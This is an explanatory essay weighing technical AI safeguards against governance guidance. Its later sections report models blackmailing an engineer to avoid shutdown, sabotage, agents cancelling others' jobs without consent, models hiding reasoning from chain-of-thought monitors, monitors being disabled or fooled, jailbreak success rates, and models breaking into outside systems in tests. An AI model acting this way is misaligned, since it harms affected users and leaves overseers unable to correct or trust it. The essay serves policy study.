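# Can technical safeguards for general-purpose AI replace governance guidance?

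## What are technical safeguards, and what is governance guidance?

General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and the software agents that companies build on them. Its risks range from fraud and faulty medical advice to help with making weapons. Technical safeguards reduce those risks by changing the AI itself or the software around it, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Lawmakers, standards bodies and the companies themselves also issue governance guidance, which sets out who must do what, how much risk is acceptable and who is accountable for harm. Both are new and incomplete, and a government short of time or expertise has reason to ask whether good enough safeguards would make writing rules unnecessary.

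### General-purpose AI

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. Narrow AI, such as a spam filter, does one task or a few similar ones. A model that handles only text can still be general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, also qualifies because researchers can adapt it to many problems within biology. General-purpose AI doesn't have to match human ability. Artificial general intelligence usually means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

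The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) compares a model, such as GPT-4, to an engine. A system, such as the ChatGPT app, combines a model with other components like a user interface. Under the report's definition, any system that runs on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose AI, even if it looks specialised. A hospital's note-taking tool would count if it ran on a large language model.

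This matters for safeguards because some are part of the model, while others belong to the surrounding system and no longer apply when somebody runs the model elsewhere. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run or modify it on their own machines, because the developer has released its trained parameters, or weights.

Developers train these models on vast amounts of data rather than programming them in the ordinary sense. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units until the output improves. No line of code holds the model's knowledge of chemistry or its habit of flattering the user, so nobody can correct either by editing the code. Much safeguard engineering is an attempt to work around this limitation.

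### Three families of technical safeguard

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into methods for developing safer models, methods for monitoring and controlling them in use, and tools for tracking models and their output across the wider ecosystem.

Developers can make a model safer by curating its training data. For example, they can remove virology papers, which may make a model better at helping with dangerous biology. Other methods change what the model does with the knowledge it has. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. In adversarial training, engineers write attacks, including "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), and train the model to withstand them. Machine "unlearning" is intended to suppress a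 harmful capability after the model has acquired it.

Once people are using the system, a content filter can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block content such as instructions for making a bomb. The company running the system can also monitor user accounts, the hardware, the model's internal computations, or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. If something looks wrong, the company can log it, alter the output, flag the activity or shut the system down. Engineers can also sandbox agents, which are systems that take actions as well as reply, so that they cannot do certain things, such as post to the internet or change files.

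Watermarks are one kind of tracking tool. In an image, a watermark is a pattern across the pixels that is too faint for people to notice but that a detector can find. In text, it is a slight bias in word choice. Researchers are also working on ways to infer whether one model is a modified copy of another, which helps when an open-weight model turns up somewhere unfamiliar. Tracking tools stop little harm directly, but investigators, online platforms and researchers who check can use them to find out where a piece of content came from or which model was involved in an incident.

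None of these safeguards works reliably in every setting, so developers combine them, a strategy known as defence in depth. A company might use a safety-trained model with one filter on requests, another on answers and a monitor over the whole conversation, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. Their version of defence in depth also includes organisational measures, controls on things outside AI, such as the reagents needed for a biological attack, and societal resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm that prevention did not stop.

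### Kinds of governance guidance

Governance guidance ranges from rules that a company writes for itself to laws that courts enforce. Companies write acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and behaviour specifications, which set out how the model should respond in various situations. Developers of the most advanced models also publish safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models reach given levels of capability or risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Many of the promises in these frameworks take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

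A safety framework also reflects a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a person, firm or society is willing to accept. AI companies have often left theirs implicit. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million, according to the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). A publicly accountable body chooses that limit, and engineers work out whether a reactor meets it.

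Voluntary codes loosely bind several companies to the same promise. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. At least 20 developers have published reports on how they manage risk under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries set up. Standards and published frameworks give such efforts a common procedure and vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework was an early one written specifically for AI.

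The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is harder to classify because signing it is voluntary, but its purpose is to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, a law in force since 2024. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks, and South Korea has passed an act with requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors.

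Liability applies mostly after harm has occurred, when people who have been harmed can seek compensation under tort or contract law. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Bengio and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Responsibility may be spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application and the person who used it, and outsiders can seldom trace a harm to a particular design choice.

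This guidance has no effect until people act on it. Institutional measures are the arrangements for doing so, such as regulators, audits, channels for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. For example, if a statute requires companies to report serious incidents, the statute is guidance, and the office with staff who can read the reports and follow them up is an institutional measure.

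### Cases on the border

An audit can combine technical work with governance. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of a model's performance and impacts, an organisation's compliance with standards and policies, or both, carried out by the company or an outside party. Suppose a law requires a developer to commission an audit before releasing a model. The auditor might run benchmarks, which are standardised tests, and organise red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. This testing is technical work, but it doesn't change the model. The risk falls because the developer had to undergo the tests and because someone who saw a bad result could hold back the release or require fixes.

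It makes sense, then, to class such an audit as an institutional measure that uses technical tests and shares their weaknesses. The main weakness, which a stricter legal duty does not remove, is the evaluation gap, the difference between what tests before release show and how a system behaves in real use.

Human oversight has both technical and governance components. Bengio and colleagues list the "human in the loop", a person who can approve or override a system's decisions, among the technical safeguards. Engineers have to build the pause and the override, but an employer determines whether the person has the time, training and authority to refuse. Outcomes of this kind are sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from people, organisations and technology acting together.

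The division between technical safeguards and governance guidance is also changing. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes governments and companies writing model evaluations, red-teaming and the tracking of AI-generated content into formal oversight requirements. A regulator can then require a technique that a laboratory once used at its own discretion.

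### What "substitute" can mean

One measure substitutes for another if it reduces the need for the other. Someone who proposes technical safeguards as a substitute for governance guidance could be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The most ambitious claim is full replacement, meaning that nobody needs the guidance once the safeguards are good enough. A critic can refute this claim by finding just one necessary job that guidance does and no safeguard could do.

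Technical safeguards can reduce the need for governance guidance to varying degrees, depending on how well they work and against which harms. For example, if a developer removes information about dangerous pathogens from the training data, and the finished model actually lacks that knowledge, a government has less reason to restrict who may download the model. The government may still want rules about fraud or privacy.

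The stopgap claim is about timing. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems' abilities change from month to month. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models as a precaution, after their own tests could not rule out that somebody might misuse the models to help create biological weapons. Such measures can give lawmakers more time to deal with the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for clear evidence risks acting too late. The claim holds only if the rules eventually arrive, because otherwise the safeguards replace them by default.

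Complements, by contrast, make each other more useful. A speedometer helps a driver tell whether she is obeying the speed limit, and the limit gives her more reason to check the speedometer. Similarly, if a law required labels on AI-generated images, inspectors could use watermarks to check the labels, and the law would give companies a reason to apply the watermarks.

The same safeguard can substitute for one institutional measure and complement another. For example, reliable logs of an AI agent's actions might reduce the need for routine inspections. They would also make liability law more useful, because a court could see whose system had caused the damage. A general conclusion about "safeguards" and "governance" can hide such differences.

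### How the question arose

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The countries there agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK commissioned the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the task to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for more. The report was to inform policy, but the statement ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations.

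The interim edition, the work of 75 experts, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Its chapter on mitigation covered only technical methods. Bengio called political, legal and social interventions "equally important" but placed them outside the scope, adding that "no technical solutions are implemented in a vacuum". In a commentary on the interim edition, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin asked whether there were technical "fixes" for the challenges of AI governance, and found no simple, complete solution in it.

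The number of experts rose to 96 for the full report of January 2025. Bengio said it aimed to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". The chapter on mitigation was now titled "Technical approaches to risk management". It discussed competitive pressure and the secrecy of AI companies, but the emphasis on engineering drew criticism, notably in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety.

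The organisers of the International AI Safety Report added shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The November 2025 update covered both safeguards and risk management. In it, Bengio and colleagues called technical safeguards "one strand" of managing risk and covered the institutional side in a separate section.

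The February 2026 edition went further, reviewing company frameworks, voluntary codes, new laws and societal resilience alongside technical safeguards. Bengio and colleagues still kept to the Bletchley terms and recommended no specific policy.

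## Why might technical safeguards be enough?

The case for putting technical work first predates general-purpose AI. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg asked how far engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technological ones. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, when the government was shifting its attention from reactors and rockets to poverty, pollution and decaying cities.

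### The technological fix

According to Weinberg, a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that harm society. The usual remedy is to persuade or force each of them to behave differently, through law, education, moral appeals or organisation. He called this social engineering and thought it slow and frustrating. A technological problem involves far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple.

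A technological fix is a device that either removes a social problem without changing anybody's attitudes or alters the problem enough to make it easier to solve. For example, if people insist on driving drunk, manufacturers can build cars that protect them in a crash. Weinberg's favourite example was the intra-uterine device (IUD), which requires one decision, whereas the contraceptive pill works only if a woman stays motivated every day. He admitted that the IUD dealt with only part of the problem in places where a man's standing depended on how many children he had.

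Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, can replace one social problem with another, and require social action to implement. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he wrote, but it gives the social engineer more options and buys time. So the best-known advocate of the technological fix rejected full replacement and defended the more modest claims that technology can reduce the need for social measures and serve as a stopgap.

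He was also too confident about the engineering. He had little doubt that huge nuclear-powered desalination plants would stand on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Desalination did spread, but very little of it runs on nuclear power. It can be harder to judge in advance whether a device is feasible than he supposed, and a government that delays a rule because it expects a technical fix risks making the same mistake.

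### The same argument for AI

A few companies train the most capable models, and a very large number of people use them. Nobody could persuade every user not to ask for help with fraud, but one engineering team can train a model to refuse. To the extent that this training works, it works even when users have no wish to behave well.

Refusal training is also part of the model, so it goes wherever the model goes. A user in a country with no AI law meets the same refusals as a user in the European Union, without any international negotiation. Advocates of clean energy research make a similar argument about climate change. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes their view that climate negotiations are a fight over who bears the burden of cutting emissions. If clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, they argue, every country will want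 it and there will be no burden to share. A safeguard that made a model more useful as well as safer could spread in the same way.

Speed is another advantage. A content filter can act before harm occurs, while a court usually becomes involved afterwards. This difference will matter more as companies hand work to AI agents. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the computer scientist David Krueger said that an automated process could act in milliseconds, while an organisation takes weeks to discuss results and reach a decision. Krueger sees this as a reason to expect that keeping people in the loop will become extremely expensive, but it is equally a reason to want safeguards that don't wait for a person.

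Engineers can also correct their mistakes quickly. If a filter blocks ordinary chemistry homework, the company can loosen it within days. A statute may take years to correct. If it defines a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it, and developers then find ways to train similar models with less, the statute will cover the wrong models until the legislature amends it.

These advantages are conditional. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. A company that can strengthen a safeguard in days can weaken it just as quickly, perhaps under commercial pressure, and without consulting anyone. Lawmaking is slow partly because it involves consulting the people the law will affect.

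### Three rules for a fix that works

Weinberg offered no test for telling good candidates for a technological fix from bad ones. Daniel Sarewitz, of Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, of Columbia University, proposed one in *Nature* in December 2008, contrasting childhood vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both are important to society and heavily researched. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson argued that vaccines work reliably even in a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system, while no method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread dominance and there is no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. The research policy writer Steven Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, attributed the difference to context, because a vaccine works everywhere but the best way to teach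 reading depends heavily on the circumstances.

Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine, for example, deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease. Among AI safeguards, a sandbox without a network connection comes close to meeting this rule, because it keeps the agent off the network no matter what the user asks. Watermarking does not meet it as a remedy for deception by fake images, because it helps only if platforms report the mark and viewers believe them.

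Sarewitz and Nelson also required that people be able to assess the effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. Clear benefits allow doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to work together on vaccination. A filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents meets this standard fairly well. Chemists can read what gets past it and judge whether the recipe would work, and hardly anybody wants such recipes to get through. Training a model to be politically even-handed does not meet the standard, because two testers with different politics could read the same answer about abortion and disagree about whether the training had succeeded, and better engineering would not settle their disagreement.

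The remaining rule is that research contributes most when it improves an existing standardised technical core. The core of vaccination is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from basic research. Content classifiers, the programs inside a filter that sort text into permitted and forbidden, have a core of this kind. Engineers were building classifiers for spam long before chatbots, and they can add new examples and compare two versions on the same test. Examining a model's internal computations for goals its developer never intended is much less settled. Researchers have several methods but no agreed way of knowing when they have found a goal, so the field looks more like teaching people to read than like vaccination.

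Whether a safeguard satisfies the rules can depend on the setting. The nerve agent filter does reasonably well on all three while the developer hosts the model, but it no longer covers the main route to harm once somebody can run the model without it. The rules are also only a rough guide. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz call the original version a broad heuristic and propose using it to screen technologies as part of a wider process of choosing among them and making policy.

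Even vaccines depend on institutions to reach people. Axios wrote in *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) that the mRNA vaccines were plausibly the best in the world, but could still fall short if distrust led millions to refuse them and geopolitics kept them from those most in need. It added that few future threats would suit a single technological solution as well as a pandemic does.

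The rules are useful for AI because of what Sarewitz advised when a problem fails them. Research may still be worth funding, but its sponsors should describe it as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and should not advertise quick success. By that standard, a government has some reason to hold back rules that a good nerve agent filter would make redundant on hosted services, but much less reason to hold back rules because researchers hope to read a model's goals one day.

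### Casper's two conditions

Much technical safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system's actions to serve the goals and intentions of the people who operate it. Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025) that even complete success at alignment would be enough for safety only if systemic effects caused no catastrophe and the people in control of the AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He considered both conditions highly uncertain.

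Systemic effects are harms that arise from many systems and people acting together. For example, a hundred employers might each use a hiring model that does exactly what the employer wants, but if the models all reject the same applicants, those people cannot get a job with any of the employers. The other condition fails whenever somebody with bad aims operates an aligned system, because the system does what that person wants. Casper expected transformative AI to spread, as earlier technologies had, rather than remain with one coalition, and he thought it almost inevitable that some developers would then be malicious or reckless.

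Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology, where engineers have virtually solved the "alignment" problem, since reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. Casper was glad that serious reactor failures are rare, but the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Weinberg had used the same weapon to make nearly the opposite point, calling the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a quick technological fix for war because it frightened leaders into restraint. He too described the resulting peace as terribly fragile, so the two men disagree mainly about how reassuring the facts are.

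Casper also argued that better alignment could increase some risks by speeding up AI development and enabling more harmful misuse. Krueger described a related problem he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, even though it is still not trustworthy.

The argument applies most directly to alignment in this narrow sense. Other technical safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, exist to stop users from getting what they want, so they offer some protection against malicious users. They offer little against a malicious developer, who decides whether to install them. Coded locks on nuclear weapons are similarly limited, since they can stop a thief but not the government that holds the codes.

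### The replies

Commenting on Casper's post, Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, objected that hardly anybody in the field thinks solving alignment would be enough. He said that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competitive races, and he asked whom Casper was arguing against. Another commenter said they worked on technical safety because of comparative advantage but gave almost all of their donations to AI governance.

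Casper answered that he was judging by conduct, and that large parts of the AI safety community, including most people who work on overseeing advanced models, interpreting their internals or studying deception, act as though alignment were enough. Byrnes called this circular, saying that Casper had defined the community as the people who do technical work and then observed that they do technical work. He also pointed to organisations that had moved towards governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had left technical alignment altogether. Byrnes has the stronger argument about what researchers believe, but neither man had figures on how the field divides its money and staff. Byrnes guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, steered people towards technical and governance work about equally, but said he didn't know the exact ratio.

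They disagreed more deeply about whether further alignment work is necessary. Byrnes argued that without it, more and more people will gain access to increasingly powerful systems indifferent to whether humans live or die, and that running those systems will be highly profitable. Casper replied that researchers were more likely than not "already sufficiently good at it". He cited the history of human conflict and engineering disasters, which suggested to him that a catastrophe would very probably not begin with people following the best safety practice of their day.

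Byrnes agreed that the chance was low, but drew a different conclusion. He thought humanity must either never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or both work out adequate practices and make sure the relevant people follow them. He compared this with biosafety, where laboratories have four levels of containment and BSL-4 is the strictest. Byrnes complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying potential pandemic viruses at BSL-2, but he didn't think this made inventing BSL-4 a waste of time. He wanted some people to develop containment technology and make it cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to adopt it, and others to argue that certain experiments should not take place.

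Casper accepted that it was good for BSL-4 to exist and said he had never meant that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He objected to the leading AI companies and their allies giving alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

The exchange does not weaken his two conditions, since Byrnes never claimed that alignment was sufficient. His suggestion that alignment is already good enough is much weaker. The disasters he had in mind involved technologies with no goals of their own. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment far harder, and past accidents cannot rule that out. Another commenter similarly objected that the post left out alignment researchers' original concern, an AI with a mind and goals of its own.

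The biosafety comparison also shows what technical work can take over from governance. Cheap, convenient containment reduces how much enforcement a regulator needs, because more laboratories will adopt it willingly. But it doesn't determine which experiments require containment or what happens to a laboratory that ignores it. Scientists could try to settle these questions among themselves. However, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the early management of nuclear weapons and biotechnology to conclude that self-policing by technical experts is never enough.

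### Would capable AI solve the coordination problem?

One commenter went further than Byrnes and rejected the idea of a never-ending institutional struggle. The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align powerful AI, the prospects for global coordination and building institutions change completely, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. On this view, the critical period will last at most a few decades, after which today's institutional difficulties will be obsolete.

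Casper suspected that the argument relied on a small regime taking over the world, which he thought unlikely. The commenter said it did not, and compared the coming changes to those that the internet and widespread democracy had forced on governments. Casper apologised for the misunderstanding, and the exchange ended without an answer to the main claim.

That claim has a plausible mechanism. *LLMs as trusted mediators* considers two rival AI laboratories that might both accept a six-month pause. A laboratory that reveals its true position gives the other an advantage, neither can make its offer conditional on the other's private willingness to agree, and even a failed negotiation reveals information. An AI that both sides trusted with their private positions might find the agreement. Forethought, a research group, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to coordinate, find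 mutually beneficial deals and hold each other to account.

However, people can fail to agree for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Krueger observed that scientists have agreed on climate change for roughly 40 years, with disappointing results. Experiments with current models also give little reason to assume that models automatically cooperate better as they become more capable.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a game where each held information that the others needed. They told every agent to maximize the group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the software answered all requests automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so its shortfall came mainly from agents not passing information on. Across the eight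 models tested, general capability did not predict performance. Eight is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced these. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 25 models, reports a similar result. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning capability or generation did.

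Similar agents can also fail together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups of agents and people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

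*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the closest test of the commenter's claim. It compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one environment, the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another and 7% for those that couldn't. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four members to sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and those episodes usually scored higher than comparable ones without interference.

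The coordinator's results give the commenter some support, since a single AI acting for everybody coordinated better. Simple instructions also helped the teams. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In another environment, agents competed to get software fixes into a release. Once they knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well as the best arrangement tested.

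None of these models is vastly more competent than people, so the experiments cannot refute a prediction about systems that are. But the repairs in these experiments were procedures, priorities and somebody in charge, which are governance guidance for software agents. The researchers could impose them, but two rival laboratories have no shared release manager. Before an AI could mediate between them, the laboratories would have to agree on who builds it, who instructs it and what happens if one of them breaks the deal.

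## How well do technical safeguards work now?

How much technical safeguards can reduce the need for rules depends on how often they fail and who is trying to bypass them. A filter that stops nearly every accidental harm may still fail against a persistent attacker, so a single success rate can be misleading. The quality of the evidence also varies. Researchers have run controlled experiments on training, but public knowledge of filters and watermarks comes mostly from expert reviews and the companies that use them.

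### Filtering the training data

Bengio and colleagues consider data filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but the results depend on the target. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that filtering does more to prevent complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, than simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. A likely reason is that weapons work draws on specialist knowledge, much of it in identifiable papers, whereas a model can pick up insults almost anywhere. Filtering also seems to work better when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target one narrow behaviour.

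Training datasets are far too large for people to read, so developers rely on automated filters, which miss some harmful documents and remove some useful ones, and filtering is harder when the text is in many languages. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on who reads it, since a paper on how a virus spreads may help both a vaccine team and an attacker. Some knowledge is too valuable to remove. For example, few businesses would buy a model trained without any programming material, even though such a model would be of little use to hackers.

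Researchers at Anthropic have studied a way to ease this trade-off, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) to particular modules inside the model, and the developer can switch these modules on or off. A company might turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, but someone would have to decide which laboratories qualify.

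Bengio and colleagues report that unlearning can make models substantially safer but rules out some beneficial uses. Current methods can also damage unrelated abilities, and the suppressed capability sometimes returns.

### Training models to behave well

Human feedback effectively teaches a model helpful habits, but the answers that people rate highly may not be the best ones. For example, a model may praise a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. Raters also struggle to judge answers to specialist questions, such as whether an elderly patient with kidney disease and a history of falls should take a blood thinner. Even a doctor with time to think would find that question hard.

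The most detailed recent experiments are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They address a failure that Anthropic had found in its own Claude models and in other companies' models. Testers gave models a strong goal in a fictional scenario and left open an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of conversations, which did not prepare them well for work as agents using software tools.

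Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and declined the unethical option reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

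However, training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had already trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on examples in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice generalised better to other situations. With about one twenty-eighth as much data, these examples produced the same improvement on the test as the largest set of test-like cases, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a further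 experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The experiments show that training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the training examples. But they involved older models and invented dilemmas, and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic and studies models' internal workings (interpretability), was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training sometimes carried over and sometimes did not. But it suggests that training which carries over is still hard to achieve reliably,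 even at a company that knows it is possible.

Part of the difficulty is that the same training can affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed, so a developer who checked only the alignment examples could not predict the difference.

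Fixing a known and measurable failure is easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours.

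These results suggest that progress on such failures could soon be fast and cheap. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could check whether they were succeeding. There is no comparable benchmark for a tendency to undermine human control.

### Resistance to attack

Refusal training has to work against attackers who adapt to it. Nearly all developers of leading models now use adversarial training, and most older jailbreaks no longer work on many of the best models. But developers need examples of an attack to train against it, so they often respond to methods attackers have already found. One public exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

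In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Developers' own figures for models released up to August 2025 show that the success rate of these attacks had been falling, but attackers allowed ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a model could resist about 93% of individual attempts and still have this failure rate over ten tries. Newer models have since replaced those in the figures, so the exact rate is out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any safeguard that people can easily test repeatedly.

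Safeguards also protect some users less well than others. In some studies, chatbots acted harmfully more often when people used a language with little training data, as is the case for many languages spoken mainly in the Global South. A company that tests mostly in English could miss this.

### Filters on requests and answers

Content filters receive one of the best assessments of any safeguard in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues call them very effective at reducing accidental harm and the risk of misuse. However, filters need extra computing power, and some attacks still get past them.

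There is some evidence from real use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (reply reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Blocked attempts show that safeguards can work outside a laboratory, but they do not show how many attempts the safeguards missed.

A filter can also fail because the company does not run it on all of a model's traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking filters for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. These figures are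 not evidence that anyone sought help with a weapon. But even an accurate filter works only where the company applies it, and testing the filter itself would not have revealed this gap.

### Monitoring

Monitoring user accounts helps companies find and exclude people who misuse a model. But some misuse is hard to distinguish from ordinary work, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who test models for safety.

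Much monitoring of AI agents depends on their chain of thought. It often reveals a flawed or harmful plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down that reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that leading AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

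Developers can accidentally make monitoring less reliable by training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, because the model can learn to mislead the monitor while continuing to misbehave. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the model was no safer.

Lindsey's team now focuses more on monitoring a model's internal activity, which might detect problems that the model never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues say such monitors could be an efficient way to detect deception but are not yet robust or reliable.

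Tests of existing monitors have had mixed results. A researcher at METR, a group that evaluates risks from advanced AI, played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR reported that current models would find this very hard because monitors would probably notice their planning. Researchers at Anthropic have built SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of evasive agent transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading monitoring systems.

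Searching old records can help find problems that live monitoring missed, but a search that is too narrow can miss them too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the company's first search missed some relevant transcripts, so the company widened the search to about 481 million.

Human supervisors are essential in some high-stakes work, such as medicine. But people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and they cannot review millions of chatbot replies as they appear. Sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can access, relies less on human judgement and works well when the agent can finish its job within the restrictions. An agent that has to book flights or send email needs access to the outside world, so a sandbox cannot remove all of the risk.

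### Watermarks and other tracking tools

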